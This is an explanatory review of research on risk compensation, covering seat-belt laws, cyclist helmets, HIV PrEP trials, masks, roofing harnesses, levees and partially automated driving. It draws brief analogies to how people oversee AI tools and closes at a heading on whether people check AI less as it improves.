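*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) covers all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, when almost every state passed a seat-belt law. Cohen and Einav tested for risk compensation by examining deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts cannot protect these people, so they can affect them only by changing how others drive.

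Cohen and Einav found that when seat belt laws raised belt use by 10%, deaths inside the car fell by about 1.3%, with no significant effect on deaths outside it. They used only the changes in belt use that the laws produced, because an individual driver's sense of danger does not decide when a state passes a law. A simple comparison of states seems to support Peltzman, since a 10% rise in belt use went with about 1.6% more deaths outside the car. But it also went with more deaths inside the car, which would mean that wearing a belt makes people more likely to die. The likelier explanation is that people buckle up where driving is dangerous. Both results changed direction when Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time.

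A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a real effect. At the upper end of Cohen and Einav's 95% confidence interval, extra deaths outside the car would offset about a fifth of the lives saved inside it, or about two-fifths in another version of their model. The data are therefore consistent with a modest shift of deaths to pedestrians and cyclists, but not with one large enough to offset the whole gain.

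Belts still saved fewer lives than the government had forecast. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, against an official estimate of 5,536. The official estimate may have been too high, because cautious people are the most likely to obey a belt law, and belts save fewer lives among people who seldom crash. If the official estimate was right and riskier driving caused the whole shortfall, then drivers offset between 46% and 73% of the expected gain.

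*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9%, and the main estimates again showed no effect on people outside the car. But in three of the four versions that gave populous states more weight, deaths outside the car rose after states moved to stricter enforcement. This is the best recent evidence for compensation with seat belts, though it depends on the choice of weights.

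Lund and Zador (1984) compared driving in two Canadian provinces, Newfoundland, which began to enforce a belt law, and neighbouring Nova Scotia, which had none. Belt use rose from 16% to 77% in Newfoundland and barely changed in Nova Scotia. They measured speeds, gaps between cars, left turns and stopping at amber lights in both provinces before and after the law. Driving changed in much the same way in each, except that Newfoundlanders slowed down on expressways. Janssen (1994), however, used a car fitted with instruments and concluded that people drove faster and less carefully with a belt on. His method can detect small changes in one person's driving that would be lost in a roadside average, but his drivers knew they were in an experiment.

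| Case | Comparison | Driving and crashes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes, Munich taxis | Drivers assigned at random | No significant change in total crashes | Probably lower, since the added crashes were milder |
| Head-and-neck restraints, NASCAR | Before and after a rule for all drivers | More accidents per race | Almost no serious driver injuries |
| Belt laws, US states, 1983–1997 | States that passed laws at different times | No significant change in accidents, in the 17 states with data | 1.3% fewer occupant deaths for 10% more belt use |
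| Belt law, Newfoundland | A neighbouring province without a law | No riskier, and slower on expressways | Not measured |

### One set of measurements, two readings

A person's safety equipment may also change how other people behave. In England, Walker (2007) measured how much space about 2,500 overtaking vehicles left a cyclist who sometimes wore a helmet. The typical gap was 1.2 to 1.3 metres, and drivers passed 8.5 centimetres closer on average when the cyclist wore the helmet. Perhaps they assumed that a cyclist in a helmet was more skilled or less fragile.

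Olivier reanalysed the same measurements in 2013 and argued that the difference did not matter for safety, because the gaps were still more than a metre. Walker looked at the data again and disagreed. Their dispute is mainly about how danger depends on distance. If every centimetre closer adds danger, drivers who pass 7% closer offset some of the helmet's benefit, but if the danger comes almost entirely from the few cars that pass very close, a small shift among cars more than a metre away changes very little. More measurements of the same kind would not settle this, because neither analysis can show how many extra collisions 8.5 centimetres would cause.

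Whether a helmet affects how fast cyclists ride depends on whether they are used to wearing one. In a 2011 experiment by Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg, adults who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without one, but adults who did not normally wear them rode at the same speed either way. Regular wearers may therefore rely on their helmets, while a law requiring helmets might not make new wearers ride faster, at least at first.

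### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the limits of the data. Suppose belts halved the chance of dying in a crash but made drivers crash twice as often. Belted drivers would die just as often as unbelted ones, yet police reports, which cover only crashes, would show belts halving the risk. Maheshri and Winston make this objection to most research based on police reports. They also reject crash tests as a measure of lives saved, because a test that shows belts cutting the risk of death by 45% leaves out the driver's choices. They trust statewide data, such as Cohen and Einav's, more, although these data can answer only a few questions.

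In an earlier study with Fred Mannering, they reported in 2006 that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and anti-lock brakes. According to Motor Authority, a car news site, carmakers replied that the sample of 1,307 drivers and 614 accidents was too small to be convincing.

Safety measures also tend to be introduced together. The American rules of the 1960s covered belts, brakes and dashboards, so Peltzman could not tell which of them drivers had responded to, if any. Britain introduced breath tests for alcohol at the same time as compulsory seat belts, and the geographer John Adams argued that nobody could confidently credit the belts with the fall in deaths that followed. American states passed their belt laws in different years, which lets researchers separate the laws' effects from national trends.

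Anderson and his colleagues provide the best test of whether drivers gradually responded to seat belts by driving more dangerously. Occupant deaths were about 5% lower in the year a strict belt law took effect than before it, and about 9% lower four or more years later. If drivers had slowly learned to rely on their belts and taken more risks, the reduction should have shrunk over time, although a continued rise in belt use could have hidden some of this effect.

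The devices also differ, which may explain more than any of the statistical problems. Evans noticed that drivers respond to changes they can feel, such as better brakes, tyres and headlights. In one test-track experiment, a car with faster acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds to cross in front of an oncoming car, and they used 0.37 seconds by accepting tighter gaps, an offset of 74%. He found no measurable response to improvements that drivers can't see, such as beams inside the doors. Belts are visible, but they affect only what happens in a crash, which most drivers rarely think about. Evans put the offset for compulsory belts between −20% and 10%.

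By this reasoning, reducing an AI tool's error rate is like improving a car's brakes, because the people who check the tool's work notice the difference every day. A measure that only limits the damage from a mistake, such as backing up the files an AI agent can edit, is more like a seat belt and might change behaviour less.

### Where "less than half" comes from

A common summary of this literature is that people compensate in many settings, but usually offset less than half of the safety gain. Writers who repeat it cite Vrolix's 2006 review of traffic research. Vrolix's general conclusion was only that changes in behaviour tend to shrink the expected gain without eliminating it, which puts the offset anywhere between 0% and 100%. The figure of one half is a reviewer's reading of studies that measured speeds, crashes and deaths in different ways, not a pooled estimate. Evans sorted 24 road-safety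 changes by the direction and rough size of the response, and thought the evidence generally too uncertain to give each one a number.

"Less than half" fits seat belts well. It looks too low for anti-lock brakes if the measure is crashes, and for the drivers who crossed in front of oncoming cars. In a few cases the offset may exceed 100%. Evans cites a five-year study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings, in which drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians at the painted crossings, relative to the number of people who used them. He thought the paint had made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful.

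## What do medicine, workplaces and flood protection show?

Road-safety researchers rarely get to decide who has a safer car, though they did with the Munich taxis. Medical researchers often assign protection at random and can also control whether people know they have it, so drugs that prevent HIV are a good test of risk compensation. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a pill that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. It doesn't protect against gonorrhoea, chlamydia or syphilis, so people who take it and give up condoms become more exposed to those infections. Cassell, Halperin and colleagues (2006), in *Risk compensation*, asked whether this kind of response might be the "Achilles' heel" of new ways to prevent HIV.

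### Why a blinded trial can hide compensation

American regulators approved PrEP in 2012 mainly because of three blinded, placebo-controlled trials, in which some participants got the drug, others got a dummy pill, and nobody knew who had which.

Suppose a drug cuts the risk from each sexual encounter by 80%, and people who know they are protected have twice as many risky encounters. In a blinded trial, both groups have the same beliefs about their protection, so they behave alike and the trial can't show the effect of this extra risk-taking. If 100 people on the dummy pill catch HIV, about 20 on the drug will. In an open-label trial, where everyone knows who has the drug, the protected group has twice as many risky encounters, and about 40 of them catch HIV. The offset share is (40 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 25%.

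Researchers blind these trials to measure what the drug does in the body without any difference in behaviour between the groups. But Dunn and Glidden (2015), in *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*, point out that a blinded trial cannot reveal risk compensation, either by comparing the groups or by following one group over time. The participants never learn that they are protected, and in the early trials they didn't know whether the drug worked either. A firm that compared two versions of an AI tool without telling its staff which was more reliable could have the same problem.

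Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, tried to get around the problem by asking participants in a large blinded trial which pill they thought they were taking. The 553 who guessed the drug already had more sexual partners than the 223 who guessed the placebo, but the gap did not widen during the trial. This is fairly weak evidence against compensation, because another 1,429 participants made no guess, and guessing that you are taking a drug that might work is very different from knowing that you are protected.

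### What happened when people knew

The best evidence comes from PROUD, an open-label trial at 13 sexual health clinics in England (McCormack, Dunn and colleagues, 2016, *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*). The researchers enrolled 544 men who have sex with men and had recently had sex without a condom. They gave about half of them PrEP at once and assigned the rest to wait a year.

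Three men in the first group and 20 in the second caught HIV. After adjusting for length of follow-up, the first group's infection rate was 86% lower. Of the three infected men in that group, one had probably caught HIV before he started taking the pills, and the other two seem to have stopped taking them before they were infected.

After a year, the two groups had similar total numbers of sexual partners, but 21% of the men on PrEP reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners, against 12% of those still waiting for it. A quarter of the men did not return the one-year questionnaire, so the difference is only suggestive, but it is consistent with risk compensation by a minority of users.

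HIV fell anyway, partly because the more a measure cuts risk, the more extra risk-taking is needed to cancel its benefit. In the iPrEx trial, the drug cut HIV infections by 44% overall and by 92% among people with detectable levels of the drug in their blood. If a measure cuts the risk from each encounter by 44%, 79% more risky encounters would cancel the whole benefit. If it cuts the risk by 92%, users would need more than twelve times as many encounters to cancel the benefit, and doubling them would offset only about 9% of it. *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour*, an interview study of men in PROUD, describes a debate that followed the same logic. People first worried that partly effective measures, such as circumcision, would lead to more HIV. As confidence in PrEP grew, they worried more about other infections.

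Knowing that the drug was real also seems to have improved behaviour. McCormack and colleagues suggest that people have less incentive to take a pill that might be a placebo. Better pill-taking probably explains much of the gap between 44% in iPrEx and 86% in PROUD, although the trials took place in different populations. An open-label trial measures the net effect of both responses, which a health service needs to know, but separating them requires extra data.

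### Did other infections rise?

PROUD's clinics found gonorrhoea, chlamydia or syphilis in 57% of the men on PrEP and 50% of those still waiting for it. But the men on PrEP came to the clinic more often to collect their pills, and had an average of 4.2 rounds of tests against 3.6. After the researchers adjusted for the number of tests, the difference was no longer significant. The firm in the earlier example had the opposite problem, because its staff checked less and so logged fewer mistakes.

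Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection*, reviewed 17 open-label studies of men who have sex with men. Most of the studies reported more sex without condoms after people started PrEP. The odds of being diagnosed with rectal chlamydia rose by 59%, and with any of the infections studied by 24%. aidsmap's *Gay men get less HIV but more STIs after starting PrEP* called the 24% rise significant, but its 95% confidence interval, from a 1% fall to a 54% rise, just includes no change.

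Randomised trials are more reassuring. Fonner and colleagues (2016), in *Effectiveness and safety of oral HIV preexposure prophylaxis for all populations*, found no difference in condom use between people given PrEP and people not given it, in both open-label and blinded trials. The findings differ partly because many of the studies that Traeger and colleagues pooled compared the same people before and after they started PrEP, while sexually transmitted infections were already rising around the world. The trials had control groups, but many of their participants did not yet know how well the drug worked.

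More recent work suggests that people can take more sexual risks without getting more infections. *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence* (2025) followed young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles and tested them every six months whether or not they were taking PrEP. While taking it, they had sex without condoms with about 2.5 more partners per six months, but had no more gonorrhoea or chlamydia. Clinics that prescribe PrEP also test their patients regularly and treat any infections they find, which may have offset the effect of the extra partners.

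Risk compensation is also harder to detect among people who already take the risk. Before anyone started PrEP, 89% of the African women studied in *Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections* (2026) had not used a condom the last time they had sex. Starting PrEP did not change that figure, which had little room to rise, though women who started did report new partners more often than women who declined. PROUD admitted only men who already had sex without condoms. Dunn and Glidden note that men who always use condoms, who have the most room to compensate, had not been eligible for PrEP trials.

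None of this reversed the main result. *Efficacy and Safety of Oral TDF-Based Pre-exposure Prophylaxis* pooled the evidence on men who have sex with men and found that those on PrEP had a 76% lower risk of HIV. So the offset share for HIV looks small in the groups studied. It is undefined for the other infections because PrEP does not prevent them. Any increase in those infections is a separate harm to weigh against the HIV infections avoided.

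### The case against the concept

Rojas Castro and colleagues argue that doctors and officials have used the fear of risk compensation to withhold protection from people who needed it. They say the same objection was raised against the contraceptive pill, treatment for syphilis, clean needles for people who inject drugs, the morning-after pill and vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. In 2015, when the evidence for PrEP was already strong, opponents of introducing it quickly said that decision-makers still lacked information about "people's own responsibility to use a condom". Rojas Castro and colleagues consider this a moral judgement about sex presented as a question about safety.

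They also object to researchers who treat any increase in sex without condoms as proof of compensation. They say researchers should ask whether the measure prevents less HIV than it should, and they found no evidence that changed behaviour had undermined any of these measures. They add that many PrEP users feel less afraid during sex, a benefit that infection counts don't measure.

In PROUD's high-risk group, giving 13 men PrEP for a year prevented about one HIV infection, and the trial's steering committee ended the waiting period early because the benefit was so clear. Withholding the drug to preserve condom use would have done far more harm than good. But Rojas Castro and colleagues go further and want the field to abandon the concept of risk compensation, which seems a mistake. They themselves recommend regular testing for PrEP users, and testing is more useful if some of those users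 are having more sex without condoms.

### Masks and roofs

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people feared that face masks would give a false sense of security. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* reports that more than 160 governments recommended or required masks, while critics expected wearers to wash their hands less and stand closer together. A street experiment in Paris by Aranguren and colleagues only partly supported the prediction about distance. People moved closer but kept most of the mask's protection.

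Researchers found a much larger response on a simulated roof. They built a section of roof with a 27-degree slope on a flat floor, and surrounded it with a virtual street, wind and sound so that it seemed two storeys up. According to Roofing Contractor's *Roofers take more risks when using additional safety gear*, the participants were students with at least a year's construction experience. They did roofing tasks wearing only a hard hat, gloves and knee-pads, then with a harness added to stop a fall, or with both the harness and a guardrail. In their own account, Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, the researchers report that better-protected participants stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent longer exposed to a fall, and that their risk-taking rose "by as much as 55%".

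That figure is a maximum, and it measures behaviour rather than injuries. A 55% rise in exposure to falls would cancel the whole benefit only if the equipment prevented about 35% or less of the harm. If the harness and guardrail together prevented 90%, the rise would cancel 6% of the benefit. Roofing Contractor claimed that workers end up "less safe overall", which the experiment can't show. The students also knew they were standing on a model a short way above the floor, so they may have been bolder than roofers at a real edge.

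### Levees and the towns behind them

Institutions, like individuals, can respond to protection. When a levee, an embankment that holds back floodwater, makes land safer, builders want to build there, councils let them and banks lend to buyers. Flood researchers call this the levee effect.

Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared house-building in the United States before and after new levees went up, and compared that change with the change in areas that had no levee. The second comparison helps because governments may choose to protect places that were growing anyway. New levees raised the rate of house-building by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades, though it weakened over time.

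A levee can keep most of its benefit even if people build faster behind it. Suppose a river floods a town every 20 years, at a cost of $100,000 per house, and a levee reduces this to once a century. The town has 1,000 houses and would have grown to 1,200 without the levee. At that size, floods would cost an average of $6 million a year without the levee and $1.2 million with it. If building speeds up by 50%, the town reaches 1,300 houses and the average loss rises to $1.3 million. The extra $100,000 a year offsets about 2% of the levee's benefit. The offset would be largest on a plain that was empty to begin with, at 12.5%.

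However, the average does not show that disasters have become rarer but more expensive. The town now has one every 100 years instead of every 20, and it costs $130 million instead of $120 million. On the empty plain, that flood would cost 50% more than it would have without the extra building. People who have never seen a flood may also prepare less for one, which would raise the loss per house. A builder who sold the houses decades earlier would pay for none of this damage.

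Some of the added danger behind a levee comes from the levee's physical effects rather than from changed behaviour. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study of one levee district on the Mississippi, where levees prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but increased the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them. New building can't explain a higher risk to a particular house. A researcher who blamed the whole increase on risk compensation would mistake some of these physical effects for changes in behaviour.

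### Hedlund's four conditions

In his 2000 lecture, James Hedlund proposed a "compensation index" for predicting whether people will offset a safety measure. In Vrolix's account of its four parts, people are unlikely to compensate if they don't notice the measure, if it doesn't affect them physically or mentally, if they have no motive to change what they do, or if someone controls their behaviour too tightly for them to change it.

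| Case | Notice it? | Affected by it? | Motive to change? | Free to change? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrEP, blinded trial | Not for certain | In body, less in mind | Yes | Yes | No change found |
| PrEP, PROUD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | More sex without condoms for some |
| Masks in Paris | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes | One to four centimetres closer |
| Simulated roof | Yes | Yes | Some, if it made the work easier | Yes | Up to 55% more risk-taking |
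| Levees | Yes | Yes | Strong | Where planning rules allow | Over 50% faster building |

The blinded trial fits the first condition but tests it poorly, because the design would have hidden most compensation anyway. The second condition has to be read broadly enough to include people who don't use the protection themselves. In Paris the experimenter wore the mask and the pedestrian moved closer, and a builder profits from a levee without living behind it. Rojas Castro and colleagues cite a similar worry that men who don't take PrEP may use condoms less because they believe it has made sex safer for everyone.

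These cases differ most in motive. A pedestrian gains almost nothing by standing closer to a stranger to give directions, whereas a builder can make a lot of money from newly protected land. Freedom matters most for levees, since a council could forbid building on the flood plain. Nobody told the students on the simulated roof to keep back from the edge, as a foreman might on a real roof.

If the motive column is filled in after seeing the result, anyone who failed to compensate can be said to have had no motive to. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, repeats a similar criticism by the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik, who argued that the theory can explain any finding. If accidents stay the same, people kept to their target level of risk, and if accidents fall, the target must have moved. The index also doesn't estimate how much of the benefit compensation cancels. For example, the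 men in PROUD met all four conditions, and PrEP still prevented most of the HIV infections.

One factor on Elvik's list, which Vrolix also reports, is whether people had already changed their behaviour because of the danger. Researchers can check this beforehand. Drivers who slow down for a narrow road are likely to speed up when it is widened. By the same reasoning, a man who uses condoms only because he fears HIV is more likely to stop when he starts PrEP than one who also wants to avoid syphilis. Similarly, a levee should attract more building where fear of floods had kept builders away.

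## How do drivers change as they get used to partly automated cars?

Modern cars help drivers in two ways. Crash-avoidance systems act only in danger. Automatic emergency braking, for example, brakes hard when the car is about to hit the one ahead. Partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Volvo's Pilot Assist, works continuously once the driver switches it on. It keeps the car centered in its lane and at a set speed and distance from other traffic, but it can't handle many ordinary situations, so the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over.

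The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) reports that most people who use crash-avoidance features leave them on all the time because they are unobtrusive, but use partial automation only occasionally. By Hedlund's conditions, partial automation should change behaviour more than crash avoidance does, because drivers feel it working and it frees their hands for something else. It is also more like the AI tool in the earlier example, which does the routine work while a person watches for mistakes.

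### A month with a car that steers

IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to volunteers for a month and filmed them driving. In the first study, ten volunteers drove Range Rovers with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but does not steer, and ten drove Volvos that also had Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported that the Volvo drivers using Pilot Assist were over twice as likely to be disengaged at the end of the month as at the start. They handled phones, adjusted the car's controls or took both hands off the wheel.

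IIHS later found errors in the Volvo data and recoded all the video. The corrected increase was more than threefold. The researchers also dropped the Range Rover group, whose footage had not gone through the same checks, so the result is now based on ten drivers.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the change would appear in other drivers. It reanalysed data from the original ten Volvo drivers (group A) and added two new groups, bringing the total to 29 people. Group B drove after Volvo updated the software to keep the automatic steering working in more places, such as curves and exits without lane lines. Group C drove after a second update made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent.

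The table shows how much of their highway driving each group spent on distracting tasks that use the hands and eyes, such as eating, grooming or using a phone. Each cell gives the figure for weeks 1–2, then for weeks 3–4.

| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist | Distracted, driving manually | Distracted, with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 5.7%, then 18.8% |
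| B (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 7.4%, then 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% |

Distraction with Pilot Assist rose over the month in groups A and B but hardly changed in group C, so only one of the two new groups repeated the original pattern. From the start, group C drivers were distracted for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist. They did much more highway driving than the other groups, and the researchers had stressed the system's benefits when training them, whereas the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may lead to distraction sooner.

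Groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it. They seem to have watched an unfamiliar system closely and then relaxed, much as Swedish drivers did after they switched to the other side of the road. Over the whole month, both groups were distracted for about 11% of their time with Pilot Assist, compared with 14% and 12%, respectively, of their time driving manually. IIHS's summary that all three groups were more distracted with the system is true of Groups A and B only in the second two weeks.

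Even the second fortnight produced little data. Groups A and B used Pilot Assist for a combined 1.6 hours in those two weeks, and the 20 drivers were distracted for a total of about 20 minutes of that time. Group A's overall rise in distraction was not statistically significant, but its rises in eating and grooming and in driving with both hands off the wheel were. Groups A and C also became more distracted when driving manually, perhaps because they were getting used to a borrowed car or to the cameras.

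Adaptive cruise control on its own seemed to have less effect. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) found in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* that the original ten Volvo drivers were no more disengaged with it than when driving manually. Having to steer may have kept them occupied. However, they rarely used cruise control alone, and other studies have found more distraction with it.

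### Learning how long a reminder can wait

Partly automated cars usually check that the driver is paying attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to these checks during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3.

At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by sensing whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If it detected none, the screen showed a silent reminder. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, a warning tone usually sounded. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed down and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip. Nudging the wheel stopped the sequence.

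Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders that ended at the silent stage rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that went further fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, though a single driver accounted for 12 of the month's 16. The drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the car went beyond a silent reminder. The share of time they had no hands on the wheel around the silent reminders rose by 33 percentage points.

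If Tesla had counted only the louder warnings and lockouts, it might have concluded that its customers were becoming more careful. But the silent reminders are also an imperfect measure of inattention, since about half of them appeared while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. The researchers also analysed behaviour only during the reminders and for ten seconds before and after, so they could not tell how attentive drivers were the rest of the time.

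IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to measure. A crash becomes more likely the longer a driver's attention wanders, so replacing long lapses with short ones could help. But if the short lapses are frequent enough, the moments of attention between them are of little use.

### Speeding tickets in Israel

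The field studies describe individual drivers in detail but include very few of them. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) instead used records of 2.6 million cars, nearly the whole private fleet in Israel. It looked at three systems that warn drivers when they leave their lane, get too close to the car ahead, or approach a pedestrian or cyclist. These systems only give warnings, so the study is about crash avoidance, not partial automation.

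In 2018, car models with these systems received about 11% to 14% more speeding tickets than models without them, after adjustment for the number of cars, distance driven and type of car. The police issued about five speeding tickets per 100 cars that year, so the difference was less than one ticket per 100 cars.

Vertlib and colleagues then used parking tickets as a sign that a car model's drivers were prone to breaking traffic rules. For models with no parking tickets, the warning systems made no significant difference to speeding. The difference grew with the number of tickets a model had. The researchers concluded that the systems encourage speeding only among drivers already prone to violations.

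A comparison of car models can't establish that warning systems make people drive faster. Carmakers might fit the systems mainly to newer and more powerful versions of a car, and people who like driving fast might be more likely to buy those versions. Those drivers would get more speeding tickets even if the warnings had no effect on how they drove. The researchers adjusted for broad categories such as family cars and sports cars, but not for age or horsepower. They also had only one year of data, so they could not check whether anybody sped up after getting the warnings.

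They also didn't know which drivers had received the tickets. One owner of a model might park illegally every week while another, who has never had a parking ticket, speeds on the highway. Together they would make it look as though the same drivers did both. Following the same drivers before and after they got the system would be much better, and assigning cars at random, as in the Munich study of anti-lock brakes, would be better still.

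### Do these cars crash less?

Crash-avoidance systems clearly prevent crashes. The largest recent study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government. The study combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. It estimates that cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the car ahead 49% less often. For crashes with a fatal or serious injury, the estimated reduction was 42%.

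This estimate already includes some kinds of risk compensation. PARTS compared how often cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often other vehicles hit them from behind. If drivers with automatic braking followed more closely or looked away more often, the extra crashes would have reduced the 49%. But if they drove more, both kinds of crash would have increased, and the comparison would not have shown the change. Vertlib and colleagues cite a study in which older drivers drove for many more hours and covered more distance after getting a collision-warning system.

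The benefit was also slightly larger in newer cars, at 52% for 2021 to 2023 models and 46% for 2015 to 2017 models. Better technology therefore more than made up for any greater reliance on it, though PARTS compared generations of cars, not drivers before and after they gained experience. Similarly, Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that a 2026 study of Mazdas by the Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of IIHS, found larger reductions in insurance claims as Mazda combined and updated these features.

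The evidence that partial automation prevents crashes is much weaker. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared police-reported crashes among Nissan Rogues and BMWs with different equipment. On highways, Rogues with partial automation and automatic braking had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with automatic braking alone. But they had 43% fewer on slow roads, where drivers seldom use partial automation, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference.

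Better headlights may explain part of the advantage of Rogues with partial automation. These cars were more likely to have good headlights, and their advantage in crashes caused by drifting out of the lane was largest in the dark. BMWs with partial automation showed no significant benefit over those with only lane departure prevention. PARTS similarly found that lane-keeping systems cut crashes in which a single car left the road by 5.3% without continuous lane centring and 4.4% with it.

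### Newer supervised systems

The Rogues and BMWs came from model years 2013 to 2019, and partial automation has become much more capable since. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive through city streets, though the driver must still watch. In *Article 39*, its dashboard of safety evidence, Tesla claims "equivalent or superior safety performance" across a range of measures. Senator Markey's office objected in a 2026 letter that the company's data are self-selected and may leave out some of the most serious crashes.

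Independent crash counts don't show whether partly automated driving is becoming riskier. AutoGuide's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* reports 1,043 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in 2025 and 826 in the first six months of 2026. As the article acknowledges, the total could rise while the risk per mile falls, because more people are using the systems for more miles.

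The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is also investigating how Full Self-Driving copes with glare, fog and dust. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles and moved to a more advanced stage in March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). In the crashes under review, the system failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or warned the driver only just before impact. A driver who had learned to rely on warnings would have had almost no time to react. These cases show how relying on the system could cause a crash, but not how often this happens.

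In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. We can infer little from this about supervised systems, because a Waymo car has no driver whose attention could drift.

### Compensation, complacency or little effect?

These results could mean that partial automation makes driving safer but drivers cancel the whole gain by paying less attention. They could also mean that it never made driving much safer. Both would produce the same crash rate, but the offset share is 100% in the first case and undefined in the second.

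The second reading explains most of the contrast with automatic braking. Emergency braking already prevents about half of rear-end crashes, and partial automation can improve safety only by preventing some of the rest. Drivers also use partial automation too little to change the total number of crashes much. Cicchino estimates that only 6% of American police-reported crashes in 2021 happened on interstate highways and were of a kind it might prevent. Volvo drivers in an earlier trial used Pilot Assist for 8% to 20% of their highway miles. If that were typical, a system that prevented all of those crashes while it was on would reduce total crashes by only about 0.5% to 1.2%.

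For the same reason, the crash data can't show that distraction is harmless. If partial automation doubled the risk of these crashes whenever it was on, the total would also rise by only about 1%. Even Cicchino's narrower comparison of BMWs was consistent with anything from 32% fewer lane-departure crashes to 17% more. To settle the question, researchers would need crash rates for miles driven with the system on and records of whether the driver was watching.

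There is better evidence that drivers pay less attention, but their reasons differ. The Autopilot drivers who nudged the wheel and went back to what they were doing were responding to the reminders more quickly than before, which suggests that their inattention was more deliberate than accidental. Some owners also believe that the technology makes multitasking safer. In the survey *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, users of General Motors' Super Cruise were the most likely to think so. 53% of them were comfortable treating the system as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. If these drivers take on other tasks because they believe the car protects them, they are compensating for a safety gain that may not exist.

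The Volvo drivers in groups A and B may also have been compensating, but complacency explains their behavior at least as well. By the second fortnight they had spent longer with a system that usually worked, but their cars were no safer than in the first. We can't tell from the video whether they had decided it was safe to eat or had stopped thinking about the road.

### Designs that keep drivers involved

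Some partial automation systems switch off when the driver steers, while others keep working as the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 regular users of both types. The Ford and Nissan systems allowed shared steering, while the General Motors and Tesla systems did not.

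The participants watched videos of highway driving and said what they would do. On a clear road, the two groups gave similar answers about keeping their hands on the wheel. When the car was about to pass a pickup and trailer touching the lane line, drivers with shared steering were 40% less likely than the other group to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the pickup was weaving.

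Most participants thought their system allowed shared steering, whether or not it did, so the difference probably doesn't come from what they knew about the design. Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers become reluctant to steer if they have to reactivate the system each time. If so, a developer could make drivers more willing to intervene without persuading them that the system is dangerous. But the survey didn't observe people driving, and people who choose a Ford or a Nissan may differ from people who choose a Tesla.

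Another option is better monitoring. Reagan and colleagues recommend tracking the driver's head or eyes, which would be harder to satisfy with a nudge of the wheel. Drivers may be willing to accept this kind of supervision. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that most drivers who had received attention reminders found them helpful and felt safer with them. However, feeling safer could itself lead some drivers to take more risk.

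The Volvo study gives some reason for caution about both approaches. Volvo said its updates also let drivers steer more before the lane centring cut out. Group C had both this change and the more urgent warnings, but was still the most distracted of the three groups. Its higher mileage and different training may explain this, but being able to share the steering evidently did not keep these drivers' attention on the road.

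## Do people check AI less as it gets better?

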